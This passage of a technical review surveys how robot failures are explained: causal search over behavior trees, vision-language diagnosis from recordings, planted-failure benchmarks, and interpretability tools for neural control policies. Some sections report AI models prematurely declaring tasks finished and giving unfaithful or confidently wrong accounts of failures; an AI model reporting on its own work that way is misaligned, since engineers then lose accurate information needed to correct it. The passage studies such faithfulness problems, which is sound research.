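The coworker needs the first pair, which is the complete repair. Unlike Halpern's definition, the search does not single out the blocked view, because it recomputes whether the reach fails instead of keeping the observed value. It also returns three pairs that the coworker can't act on, and does not mark the useful one.

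The explanation also depends on the question she asks. If she asks why the robot requested help, the search can find an explanation with a single change, that the sequence failed. It then stops before checking the pairs, so she has to ask next why the sequence failed.

Such follow-up questions let a person trace a cause back through earlier moments. In one of Love and colleagues' examples, a robot gives people memory exercises, and a caregiver asks why it ended the session instead of repeating a sequence of symbols. The explanation is that the user's frustration was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The caregiver can then ask why the frustration was 0.8, and the program searches the stored values from earlier ticks. This can continue until the program reaches a variable for which the designer listed no influences. If a gripper's offset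 were such a variable, the answers here would also end at "too far to the left".

### How Love and colleagues tested it

To test the method, Love and colleagues ran the same behavior tree twice with one condition changed. They found the first point where the robot behaved differently, had the program explain the difference, and checked whether the explanations included the changed condition. They did in all 706 cases with randomly generated trees. For the memory exercise, they compared a typical simulated user with users who had, for example, no memory or a high level of frustration. The robot's behavior differed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the explanations included the changed condition in all 196.

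This test does not penalise a program for giving many explanations, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The memory exercise produced an average of 8.5 explanations per question, and 38 for some questions. When the simulated user had no memory, the average was more than 18. A program that listed every variable with any influence on the event would also score 100%, but a caregiver could do little with that list or with so many explanations. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the explanations, for example by keeping only causes that somebody can act on.

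The designers also gave the program a model of how attention, memory and frustration affect a user, and the simulated user in the test followed the same rules. The results therefore show that the search works when the model is right, but not how well it would work with a real person, whose frustration the robot would have to estimate.

The method assumes that everything is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. The program reruns a node's code with different inputs to find out what the node would have done. This is easy for a node that compares the battery level with a limit. For "detect screw", the program would need a picture taken without the box in front of the camera, which doesn't exist. For "pick screw", it would have to move the arm or simulate the grasp, and a real grasp may succeed once and fail the next time. The method is therefore better suited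 to explaining what a robot decided than why a physical action went wrong. Love and colleagues name determinism as the method's biggest limitation and suggest replacing the fixed rules with probabilities, as in Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's networks.

A large model can also slow the search. The memory exercise has a tree of 33 nodes, plus 26 variables that describe the situation, and these produce a causal model with 177 variables. If each had two alternative values, there would be 354 single changes to test and more than 62,000 pairs of changes. In practice, the search considers only variables that could have influenced the event and usually stops early. Love and colleagues report that it ran in real time.

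*Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026), a more recent three-page conference paper from the same group, extends the approach to what a robot believes. It lists noise and uncertainty among the difficulties for such explanations. In the case of the misplaced cube, if a badly calibrated camera led the robot to believe that its gripper was in the centre, the robot decided correctly to release the cube, and the technician needs an explanation of the belief. The paper's abstract describes methods for generating explanations of this kind but gives no test results.

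## Naming causes from video and logs with language models

A causal model can name only causes among the variables its designer chose, but a language model can name causes for which nobody wrote a variable or a checker. Given a recording of the gearbox robot at the bin, it could answer that the bin is empty, that a coworker's sleeve is in front of the camera or that the lamp is reflecting off the screws. It also works for robots without named steps, because it needs only video or logs. But it can draw only on what the recording contains and on what it learned elsewhere about how robots fail.

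### From set phrases to free text

In the neural network that Das and colleagues trained in 2021, an encoder converted the names of nearby objects into a list of numbers. A decoder combined this list with the robot's measurements and wrote the explanation one word at a time, always choosing the most probable next word. They trained the network on 60 simulated kitchen failures. Its 82% accuracy in the office was measured on only 12 more failures, each sampled at ten moments.

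The network wrote its sentences without a template, but its training labels were set phrases. Viewers identified failures about as well from the network's sentences as from scripted ones. This shows that the network could reproduce useful phrases, but it doesn't show that freely worded explanations work as well as a template.

Das and Chernova then described the robot's surroundings as a scene graph, which lists objects and the relations between them, such as a milk carton being behind a box. Their method ranks these relations to choose which ones to mention.

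*REFLECT* (2023) describes a system that puts its questions to a general language model. It works in four steps:

1. Software converts data from several kinds of sensors into a description of what happened.
2. It arranges this description in layers, from detailed observations to a short summary of the task.
3. It asks the language model a series of questions that lead to an explanation of the failure.
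4. A planner, also based on a language model, uses the explanation to correct the failure.

Suppose the gearbox robot drops a screw on its way to the caddy. An invented summary shows how the layers could help:

```
Task      place two screws in the caddy: one is missing
Subgoals  pick screw: done; place screw: no screw in the caddy
Events    gripper closes; arm starts to move; sharp noise; arm stops
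Readings  gripper width, arm position, sound level, objects in view
```

The program could first identify which subgoal failed, then look up the events around it and prompt the language model for an explanation. The noise after the arm started to move is evidence that the screw fell out of the gripper. Without a microphone, the model would have less evidence for this explanation.

*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) used REFLECT as a baseline on a robot without a microphone, and notes that the missing audio may have lowered REFLECT's results. The paper measured the share of explanations that agreed with the known cause, which tests diagnosis more directly than most later work does.

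A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text, so it does not need a separate program to describe the scene. AHA (Duan and colleagues, 2024) is one such model, trained on simulated failures. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that AHA explains failures in free text and that its data cover 79 simulated tasks and seven types of failure. A technician learns more from "wrong target object" than from "pick failed". "Incomplete grasp" mostly renames the failed action, since she still doesn't know whether the camera, the arm or the object was at fault.

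### Language models and behavior trees

A language model can also read the state of a behavior tree, as in *A Generalizable Architecture for Explaining Robot Failures Using Behavior Trees* (Tagliamonte, Maccaline and colleagues, 2024). Combining the two could make explanations easier to read and let a coworker ask follow-up questions in her own words.

If the tree contains only "detect screw: FAILURE", the language model has no more information about the failure than Han and colleagues' search algorithm. It may add that the bin is probably empty, but this comes from general knowledge about bins. A template can't add a cause this way because it only inserts names from the record, so free wording is riskier when the record contains little detail. If the tree also contains the results of assumption checkers, the language model can select the relevant violation and phrase it for the listener,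 but any mistakes in the checks will carry over into the explanation.

### Planting failures with known causes

Researchers need many failures with known causes to train and test these models, and real failures rarely come with a reliable diagnosis. They therefore plant the failures themselves. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboFAC*, start from a program that completes a simulated task and replace part of it with code that introduces an error. The robot may skip a step, choose the wrong object, move to the wrong position, turn its hand the wrong way, grip too loosely or act at the wrong time. For a position error, they write

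*p̃* = *p* + *δp*

where *p* is the correct position of the hand, *δp* is the planted offset and *p̃* is where the hand goes. If the unmodified program would have succeeded, the offset passes the but-for test, and nobody has to infer the cause from the video.

As with the simulated cubes, an engineer cannot learn from the data why the hand was in the wrong place, because the researchers' code put it there. The 480 real failures in the RoboFAC data have the same limitation because a person steered the arm by remote control. A model trained on these failures can learn to describe bad movements, but not to trace them to a fault in the robot.

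Pacaud and colleagues made failure examples from real recordings too. Because they could not change movements the robot had already made, they changed the instruction that accompanied the recording, or replaced the final image with the first one so that the robot seemed to have done nothing. Grislain and colleagues also pair recordings of successful actions with the wrong instructions. In one example, a robot turns a pink cube to the right, but the new instruction is to turn it to the left.

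Such examples teach a model to compare a movement with an instruction, but they contain no physical cause of failure. The robot turned the cube as instructed, and the attempt counts as a failure only because a researcher later changed the instruction.

Planted failures can also be tidier than real ones. Ye and colleagues discard simulated runs in which the robot hits something unexpectedly or its joints jump, so that the planted error is the only thing wrong. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the accidents that would be hardest to explain. To check whether their planted failures were realistic, Pacaud and colleagues ran a robot program on 92 simulated tasks and labelled three failures per task. Failure types occurred in similar proportions in the two sets. That is reassuring for detecting failures, but missed grasps can be equally common in two sets and still have quite different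 causes in each.

### Detecting failures in recordings

The largest group of results is about whether a model can detect that a robot failed. Grislain and colleagues' model outputs only "success" or "failure". They paired half of their simulated recordings with the wrong instruction, and the model classified about 91% of all the simulated recordings correctly. On real recordings, its best version reached 74%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL, a larger general model that had no training on failures.

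Grislain and colleagues also report that it detected 89% of failures of the kinds used to train AHA, compared with about 70% for AHA. The test contained 400 failures and no successes, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. The result therefore means little without a false alarm rate for the same kind of recording.

Guardian, Pacaud and colleagues' model, also gives a yes-or-no verdict, but it first writes out its reasoning. To check an action, it compares images from before and after. To check a plan, it compares the plan with the instruction and an image of the scene. They trained it on more than 30,000 examples and tested it on three sets of real recordings:

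| Test | Guardian, actions | GPT-4o, actions | Guardian, plans | GPT-4o, plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 86% | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail | 77% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| RoboVQA | 85% | 79% | – | – |

GPT-4o is an older model, so its scores are a poor guide to what general models can do now, and Guardian's errors are more informative. Across four test sets with detailed labels, Guardian recognised 96% of failures in which nothing had moved, but only 61% of those in which the robot had handled the right object and left it in the wrong place or state. The gearbox robot's program reports success even when the robot puts a screw in the wrong compartment, so a detector with this weakness would often miss the same failures as the program.

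Detecting a failure is useful even without knowing its cause. When Pacaud and colleagues let a robot retry or replan after Guardian flagged a failure, its success rate on ten simulated tasks rose from 45% to 54%. Another recent benchmark, *FailBench* (2026), also tests how reliably vision-language models judge whether a robot's task succeeded.

### Scoring types, corrections and reasons

*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) trains a model to give a success verdict, a failure type and a correction. There are four failure types: the hand is in the wrong position, or the gripper closes too weakly, closes too late, or opens when it should not. "Closed too weakly" can explain why a screw fell but not why the grip was weak, and the model has no separate output for that. The correction can be to move the hand or change what the gripper does, whatever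 the underlying fault is.

For RoboFAC, Ye and colleagues wrote eight kinds of questions about each task, including whether the robot failed, at which step, with what type of error and why. They trained a model on 60,000 question-and-answer pairs from simulation. It averaged 79 out of 100 in their tests, compared with 57 for GPT-4o, but on real recordings the scores were 69 and 66. These averages combine explanations with easier questions, such as what task the robot is doing, so they don't show how often either model correctly diagnosed a failure.

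The same model did badly in Pacaud and colleagues' tests, correctly judging 25% of the actions in RoboFail and 2% of the plans in UR5-Fail. Since half of the UR5-Fail plans were correct, guessing would have scored about 50%. The 2% score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer to a kind of question it had not seen in training, rather than misjudging nearly every plan.

Ye and colleagues also used their model to correct a real robot on four tasks. With up to five attempts, the robot succeeded in 47.5% of trials without corrections, 56.25% with corrections from GPT-4o and 61.25% with their own model's instructions for moving the hand. If each task had 20 trials, which would fit the published rates, the two models differed by only four successes in 80 trials. The robot could follow an instruction to move left even if nobody knew why it was too far to the right.

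*ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates detecting a failure from explaining it. It scores a model on whether it detects a failure and on its answers about when the failure began, which of ten types it was and why it happened. The ProTracer method combines video with data about the arm. In one recording, the arm data show the gripper opening too early at 13.7 seconds, while the video still looks normal. The resulting spill is not visible until 16.4 seconds.

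ProTracer first notes at each moment whether each gripper is opening, closing or still, and whether each arm is moving. It then divides the recording into phases in which these values change as little as possible. For a phase from moment *s* up to moment *e*, the cost is

*C*(*s*, *e*) = ∑_*c* min_*v* (number of moments at which signal *c* differs from *v*)

Here *v* is the value that fits the phase best. If a gripper closes for three moments and then stays still for three, a single phase has a cost of 3, while two phases have a cost of 0. The program therefore puts a boundary where the gripper stops closing. It selects images from the resulting phases and uses fixed rules to describe the movements between them. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then describes the images and combines both descriptions into a diagnosis.

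Dong and colleagues tested this on short recordings, which average 12 seconds, and on 100 longer ones, which average 54 seconds. The percentages below are rounded, and the reason scores are out of 100:

| System | Short: detected | Short: type | Short: reason | Long: detected | Long: type | Long: reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViFailback-8B, trained on similar short recordings | 98% | 58% | 63 | 68% | 12% | 23 |
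| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video only | 96% | 50% | 54 | 67% | 39% | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video and raw arm data | 98% | 60% | 62 | 68% | 39% | 36 |
| ProTracer | 99% | 73% | 69 | 87% | 58% | 49 |

Models that detect almost every failure are much worse at identifying the cause. The detection scores for short recordings also overstate how well the models detect failures. Judging from the published error rates, the test had 406 failures and 49 successes, so a program that always answered "failure" would have been right 89% of the time.

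Images and arm data give ProTracer different information about a failure. Without the arm data, it found the start of the failure to within half a second in 31% of cases, down from 71% with both. Without images, it chose the right type of failure only 15% of the time, because the arm data do not show which object the robot is handling.

Choosing the right type and finding the reason are also different tasks. In a variant of the method, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short lessons from its mistakes on 50 other recordings. One lesson was that losing an object on the way counts as a "closing error", not a "wrong placement". With these lessons, its type score on the short recordings rose from 73% to 78%, but its reason score stayed at 69. It had apparently learned how the researchers use their labels without getting better at explaining failures.

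### Plausible causes without evidence

The score a model gets for its explanation of a failure depends on where the reference answer comes from. Dong and colleagues' annotators worked from the video and arm data, and another language model, GPT-5, compared each generated reason with theirs. If the gripper opened because of a loose wire that nobody could see, the annotators could not have included the wire in the reference answer, so a model could agree with them perfectly and still miss the cause.

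RoboFAC's reference answers have a firmer basis, because the researchers knew which error they had introduced. But GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations from the video and a description of that error, and a language model scored the answers for correctness, relevance and completeness. An honest answer that the video does not show the cause could lose points for completeness, and a detailed guess might gain some.

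Pacaud and colleagues had a person examine 300 of Guardian's written explanations. In every case, the verdict followed from the stated reasoning, a property they call faithfulness. A faithful explanation can still misdescribe what happened. Between 68% and 93% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the test, began with an incorrect description of the images. In one failure, for example, Guardian judged that the robot had grasped a plate when it had not.

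The danger of a confident but wrong explanation is greatest when the recording doesn't contain the cause but one cause is common. Das and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations learned from what ordinary viewers write could not separate failures that look alike, such as a grasp that fails because the arm can't reach, because the object is hidden or because the software has misread the image. In the workshop where an empty bin causes 80% of the failures, a language model that always gives the empty bin as the cause will be wrong about the other 20%, and the wording of those explanations will be just as certain.

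A good guess is better than nothing if the message makes clear that it is a guess. If the robot says "I can't see a screw. The bin is probably empty, but something may be blocking my camera," the coworker knows to look before she fetches more screws. If it says only "The bin is empty," she has no reason to look first, and an engineer can't tell from the message that the robot has no way to check.

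### Testing with identical recordings

Researchers can expose such guesses by presenting failures that look the same but have different hidden causes. If an empty bin is one of two causes staged equally often, a model that always blames it will score about 50%, compared with 80% in the workshop. The correct answer is that the recording doesn't show which cause was responsible. The researchers should then add a reading that distinguishes the causes, such as the bin's weight, and check whether the model now names the right one. Otherwise a model that never named a cause would pass.

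Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated failures of this kind. A two-armed robot opens a cabinet by turning a key with one hand while pushing the door with the other. The door opens only if the robot pushes hard enough while the key is turned. The required force varies between attempts, and no sensor measures it.

Suppose a robot pushes a door with one hand and turns the key with the other, but the push peaks at 100 newtons and ends before the key turns. If the door needed 80 newtons to open, only the timing was wrong. If it needed 150, the push was also too weak. The door stays shut in both cases, and the images and sensor readings are the same.

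In 119 of the 758 attempts, the timing was wrong and the push was too weak. Bonin and colleagues replayed each of these attempts with changes. Correcting the timing alone opened the door in 3 of them, lowering the required force alone opened it in none, and doing both opened it in all 119. The two faults therefore jointly caused the other 116 failures, although the researchers had introduced only the delay. If a dataset had listed the delay as the whole cause, its explanation would have been incomplete for those 116 attempts.

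They then trained a simple program on each sensor in turn to separate attempts with bad timing from attempts with both faults. Its score is the probability that it ranks one attempt of each kind in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. When the hand with the key was late, they calculated that no program could score above 0.500 from the robot's recordings. No sensor gave a score above 0.554, and the images from three cameras gave 0.415. With access to the hidden force, the score was 1.000. No vision-language model could therefore have done better than chance from the same recordings.

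Bonin and colleagues tested a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on an easier question than these pairs pose. They asked it which hand was late and gave it two images that contained the answer. Its score depended heavily on the wording, ranging across three versions of the question from 0.468 to 0.976 when the key hand was late and from 0.368 to 0.973 when the pushing hand was late. A simple program that read the model's internal values scored above 0.98 for both, so the model had extracted the information from the images, but its answers did not reliably reflect it. The study did not test a vision-language model on the pairs themselves, so it does not show how often one would confidently name a cause it could not know.

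The wrong choice of sensors can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. A sensor on the pushing hand gives similar readings for a late key and a stiff lock, because in both cases the hand pushes normally and the door does not move. A robot that relied on this sensor would push harder and fail again. Sensors on both arms could identify which hand was late, but only when the delays followed the schedule in the main experiment. When the arms started at random times, scores were close to chance even with the positions of both arms.

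Bonin and colleagues also tested whether a robot could recover without naming a cause it could not determine. They allowed two repair attempts for each of 386 failures caused by timing, force or both. A program that always named a single cause repaired 211. Another program checked only whether the hands had acted at the same time, then corrected either the timing or the force. If the door still didn't open, it corrected both. It repaired 297, as many as a program that was told the true cause, although it needed the second attempt more often. Correcting both timing and force from the start also repaired 297, but the robot had to push harder in all 386 cases instead of 323, which could matter if the door or lock is fragile.

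## Finding causes inside a neural control policy

Bonin and colleagues could tell from a vision-language model's internal values which of a robot's hands had been late, even when the model's own answer was wrong. Researchers can examine a neural control policy's internal values in the same way. They have particular reason to do so because such a policy gives no signal when an action fails or an assumption doesn't hold, and it computes its next movement the same way whether the run is going well or badly.

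*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes just short of a bowl. An engineer who watches the recording can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper too early. She can ask the model for an explanation, if it can write one, examine the numbers inside the network, or run the policy again with something changed and see whether it still fails.

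### Asking the model why it failed

General-purpose AI models can now control a robot arm by choosing where the gripper should go next, and can describe what they did. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) tested six such models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 44% of its attempts at its highest reasoning setting. When a model gave up or declared a task finished, it had to write down what information would have helped it at the start. The researchers treat these notes as hypotheses and warn that they may not explain the failures accurately.

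One hypothesis that appears in many of the notes was checked, that the arm stopped short of its target. It did, covering on average 64–72% of the commanded distance, depending on the model. The share of failure notes that mention this varies far more between models than the shortfall itself, from 16% for Gemini-4 Argon to 91% for Claude Opus 5. If a note doesn't mention the problem, an engineer can't conclude that the arm moved accurately.

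A note that does mention it may still give the wrong reason. The models often attributed failures to a limit on the arm's movements, but their instructions had said that a safety system would cut off excessive movements, so they may have repeated this instead of inferring it from what happened. Espinola and colleagues measured the shortfall but did not test whether it caused the failures. In 287 of the 1,400 failed attempts, the model wrongly declared the task finished, so it wrote its note without having detected any failure.

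In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in 800 simulated attempts at tasks that require memory, and it failed 63 times. They sorted the failures into classes such as declaring the task complete too early or pressing a button too late, and they state that these classes describe behavior, not internal causes.

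In one task, a cube slides back and forth across a target, and the robot must press a button to stop it there on a given arrival, such as the second. Twelve of the 23 failures were accidental presses. The model had written that it was only moving closer, and its commands support this, because they sent the gripper to a height of 3.2 to 4 cm, compared with 0.8 to 1.8 cm for intended presses. In the other 11 failures, the robot pressed too late. The model had written which arrival it was waiting for, but Jedlicki and colleagues did not compare its count with the cube's movements, so it may have timed the press badly or lost count.

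*Breaking the Average* (Daba and AlAkwa, 2026) relies much more on what a model writes. It proposes asking π0.5 why it chose an action and treating the answer as the root cause. In the paper's example, the robot reaches for a mug from above and hits the shelf over it. When an engineer asks why, the policy answers that a grasp from above is statistically the safest for cylindrical objects. The engineer then adds an instruction that forbids grasping from above and suggests grasping from the side. The dialogue is an illustration, and the paper offers hypotheses about how well the method will work but no results.

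Even if the new instruction worked, it would not confirm the policy's answer, because a grasp from the side avoids the shelf regardless of why the policy reached from above. The policy also produces its answer in a separate computation, after a prompt switches it from choosing actions to explaining them. That computation may not draw on what made the policy choose the grasp.

### Testing whether an answer is faithful

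An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the behavior. Daba and AlAkwa plan to score whether the policy's explanations match its movements, but an unfaithful explanation can pass that test. For example, "I grasped from above because that is safest for cylinders" matches a grasp from above even if the mug's shape did not influence the choice of grasp.

A better test is to check what the answer predicts. If the mug's shape is the reason, the policy should be less likely to reach from above for an object of another shape in the same place. An engineer can swap the objects and run the policy again. She should also change something the answer doesn't mention, such as the mug's color. If the color affects how the policy reaches, the answer left out a cause.

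She can also introduce a cause of failure herself, for example by shifting the camera two centimetres in half of the runs without telling the model. If the model's explanations mention the camera equally often in both halves, they aren't evidence that the camera was at fault.

Jedlicki and colleagues tested their own diagnosis this way. GPT-6 Astra had failed all 50 attempts at one task in an earlier series, and they concluded that it was judging left and right from a camera that faces the robot and so shows them mirrored. After they added a sentence about this to its instructions, it succeeded in all 50 attempts. This is much stronger evidence than a written explanation from the model, because the failures stopped when the researchers removed the supposed cause.

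### Reading a policy's activations

Many policies output only movements, so engineers have to study the network itself. Each layer outputs a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer uses as input. The simplest way to interpret activations is probing. An engineer records the activations during many runs and labels each moment with a fact, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl. She then trains a simple program, the probe, to predict the fact from the activations. If the probe predicts correctly on new runs, the activations contain that information.

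However, the policy may not use the information that a probe can decode. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied three robot policies in more than 25,000 runs. They report that probes could decode grounding, the link between the instruction and the scene, with over 99% success, and conclude that the problem arises later, when the policy turns this information into action. With this evidence, an engineer could rule out that the policy never connected the words to the objects, but she would still have to find the actual cause.

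A single activation usually mixes many facts, so people can't give it a meaningful name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these facts. It approximates a list of activations *x* by adding up fixed directions *u*ᵢ, each with a weight *α*ᵢ that is zero or positive:

*x̂* = *b* + ∑ᵢ *α*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* ∑ᵢ *α*ᵢ, where the first term measures the approximation error and the second penalises large weights. With a suitable *λ*, nearly all the weights are zero at any moment. The few directions in use, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as the gripper being about to close.

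*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) found features for basic movements and for meanings, and others that respond only to particular recordings. Features that respond only to particular recordings are little help in explaining a failure in a new workshop. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the study classed at most one in ten features as general, and fewer than one in 200 for the OpenVLA policy. Swann and colleagues also found that further training on small datasets increases this memorisation of particular recordings.

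Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low numbers to Swann's method. Swann's group averaged all the activations for an image before looking for features, and a person named each feature by inspecting the recordings in which it was active. Ahmed's group analysed the activations for each image patch, word and action separately, and kept a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time when the feature was active in new recordings. They found many features that kept their meaning in new situations.

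In *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026), people classify a sample of features by hand, and a program classifies the rest from measurements such as how many recordings a feature is active in and how long it stays active. An engineer could use this classification to decide which features to study, but it would not show which ones mattered in a particular failure.

### Changing activations while the policy runs

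To find out whether a policy uses some information, an engineer has to change it. In activation patching, she gives the policy two inputs that differ in one respect, such as instructions to put a mug on the left plate or the right plate. She saves the activations from the first run, then repeats the second but replaces one layer's activations with the saved ones. For layer *ℓ*, the effect is

effect(*ℓ*) = *M*(second run, with saved activations at *ℓ*) − *M*(second run)

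where *M* measures how far the predicted movement is from the correct one. If the error changes a lot, that layer carries information that matters for the movement.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied the method to two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO-10 tasks and altered the instructions in five ways. Both policies reacted strongly when a direction was reversed, such as from left to right, but much less when an object's name was replaced with the name of something absent from the scene. Such a policy might carry on almost as usual when asked for a tool that isn't there. The experiments can't confirm this, because the researchers only compared the predicted movements with the demonstrations and never had the robot carry out those predictions.

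Patching requires a separate run for every change. Attribution patching, a common shortcut, estimates all the effects at once from the slope of *M* at the current activations. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5, so an engineer who relied on the shortcut for π0.5 could easily blame the wrong layer.

The estimates also suggested that altered instructions sometimes reduced the error in late layers. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest this may be self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for a disturbance in earlier ones. If so, an engineer could change an important layer and see little effect.

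Another method is to change the camera image instead of the activations. A program masks parts of the image and measures the effect on the robot's action or on the whole run. Ko classifies *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) as this type of work.

Steering fixes selected activations at a chosen value while the policy runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) selected neurons whose outputs correspond to words such as "slow" or "fast". In simulation, activating a group of "fast" neurons in OpenVLA made the robot's hand move about 28% farther on average than activating a "slow" group.

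The results on a real arm were more mixed. The robot carried a toy penguin lower with "low" neurons active, and activating "slow" neurons led to smaller planned movements of a toy seal. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference compared with no steering. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered movements, and the researchers compared them with what the steered policy would have done at each step. The test therefore doesn't show how a whole run would go at the slower speed.

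Steering shows that certain neurons can slow a robot down, but not that they caused a particular slowdown. Similarly, knowing that glare can make a robot miss screws does not establish that glare caused one particular miss. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

### From named features to a diagnosis

Ahmed and colleagues use named features to diagnose failures as they happen. Their system, MIND, computes a score that rises when the features behave differently from those in successful runs. The difference between the score *s* and its usual value *s̄* is a sum:

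*s* − *s̄* = ∑ⱼ *w*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ − *z̄*ⱼ)

Here *z*ⱼ is a measurement such as how often a feature has recently been active, *z̄*ⱼ is its average in successful runs, and *w*ⱼ is a weight that the system learned from earlier runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bowl grasped" is active in 60% of images in successful runs but in none from the current run, and that its weight is −5. The feature then adds −5 × (0 − 0.6) = 3 to the score. MIND reports the features that add the most, and a language model puts them into words. For the gripper that closed short of the bowl, MIND can report that the policy closed the gripper too early, because "gripper closing next" was active while "gripper near bowl" was not.

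MIND detects failures well. With π0.5 in simulation, it had a 99.1% chance of ranking a failed run above a successful one. Its diagnoses were much less reliable. The written note gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 failures on a real robot. A mechanical rule applied to the same record was right about as often on the OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor diagnoses to their list of concepts, which covers too few stages of each task.

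A longer list might improve the descriptions, but it would not establish causes. MIND reports the features that triggered the alarm, and, as in Cao and colleagues' calculation, these can be symptoms of the failure rather than causes. To show that a feature caused a failure, researchers would have to correct that feature in the failed run and let the robot continue.

Ahmed and colleagues changed features during runs only to check that the policy acts through them. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, fixing one feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, the same test moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction, which they attribute to how this policy encodes its decisions. An engineer who relied on such a feature's name to correct the robot's movement would make the error worse.

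### Ko's fault-isolation query

Ko uses Halpern's definition of an actual cause to set out what a test for the cause of one particular failure should include. The test, a fault-isolation query, examines components of the policy such as features or neurons and has four parts:

*Q* = ⟨*X*, *x*′, *W*, *Y*⟩

The engineer changes the components *X* to the values *x*′, holds the components *W* at the values they had in the failed run, and observes the result *Y*. A good query must meet four conditions:

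- *X* may include components at any step of the run, because small errors can build up over many steps.
- Some sequence of observations could produce *x*′. Otherwise the change may prevent the failure only by putting the network into a state it would never reach.
- The engineer searches for *W* in each case instead of fixing it in advance, because another component may take over when she repairs the first.
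- *Y* is whether the failure still happens in a complete rerun, since a change in the next movement may make no difference in the end.

Ko examines six families of methods, and none meets all four conditions. Probing changes nothing in the policy. Activation patching usually changes one step and tests only its effect on the immediate output. Steering can cover a whole run and its outcome, but it may use unrealistic values, and it doesn't hold other components fixed.

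### A robot that does not brake

In Ko's example, a simulated robot is 2 m from a person and moving towards them at 1 m/s. The failure is that it comes within 0.3 m. The policy has three components. A hazard signal *h* is 1 when a person is in view and triggers braking. A suppressor *s* blocks the braking while the robot has a task. A drive *g* speeds the robot up whenever its speed *v* drops below 1 m/s. The acceleration is

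*a* = −2*h*(1 − *s*) + *g*, where *g* = 4 × max(0, 1 − *v*)

In the failed run, *h* and *s* are both 1, so the braking term is zero. The speed never drops, so the drive stays idle. The robot covers the 1.7 m to the limit in 1.7 seconds.

Suppose an engineer removes the suppressor for the whole run. The robot starts to brake, but as it slows down, the drive pushes it forward again. The two forces balance when 2 = 4(1 − *v*), which gives a speed of 0.5 m/s. The robot still comes too close, at 3.3 seconds instead of 1.7. The formulas also give the results of other changes:

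| Change | Speed | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 m/s | 1.7 s |
| Remove the suppressor for the first 0.1 s | Drops to 0.8 m/s, then recovers | 1.8 s |
| Remove the suppressor throughout | Settles at 0.5 m/s | 3.3 s |
| Hold the drive at 0 | 1 m/s | 1.7 s |
| Remove the suppressor and hold the drive at 0 | Drops to 0 | None |

The suppressor plays the same role as the blocked view in the distant-bin case. It is an actual cause with responsibility 1/2, because removing it prevents the failure if the drive stays at its observed value of 0. The idle drive is not a cause, but the robot will still reach the person unless the engineer deals with it too.

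### Why the methods disagree

An engineer who investigated this robot with existing methods would get conflicting results. A probe would show that the hazard signal was active, so she would know that the policy had detected the person but not why it failed to brake. If she masked the person in the camera image, the robot's behavior wouldn't change, because the suppressor blocks the braking either way. From this, she might wrongly conclude that the policy can't detect people.

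If she patched the suppressor only at the first step, the policy would immediately brake at full strength, and the suppressor would look like the whole cause. But in a complete rerun, this patch would delay the breach by only 0.1 seconds. If she patched it at every step, the robot would still come too close, and she might decide that the suppressor was not a cause. If she ended that rerun after three seconds, however, the patch would appear to have worked.

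Steering would not resolve the question either. If she weakened the suppressor to *s* = 1 − *α*, the robot would settle at a speed of 1 − *α*/2 m/s. At *α* = 1, the suppressor is off and the robot still moves at 0.5 m/s. To stop it, she would need *α* = 2, which sets *s* to −1, a value the policy can't produce.

All these measurements are correct, and they conflict only if she reads each one as identifying the cause of the failure. The probe shows what information the policy had. Patching one step shows how the suppressor affects the next movement, and patching every step shows whether removing it is enough to prevent the failure.

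Ko's own answer shares a weakness with the blocked view. It relies on a combination that could never occur, in this case a slowed robot with an idle drive. The condition about realistic values applies to the change *x*′ but not to the components the engineer holds fixed.

### From the toy case to a real policy

This position paper reports no experiments on real policies. Ko designed the suppressor to be the cause in the example, so the answer was known in advance. The example has three components with clear functions, while a real policy may have millions of features, many of which may be inactive until something else changes.

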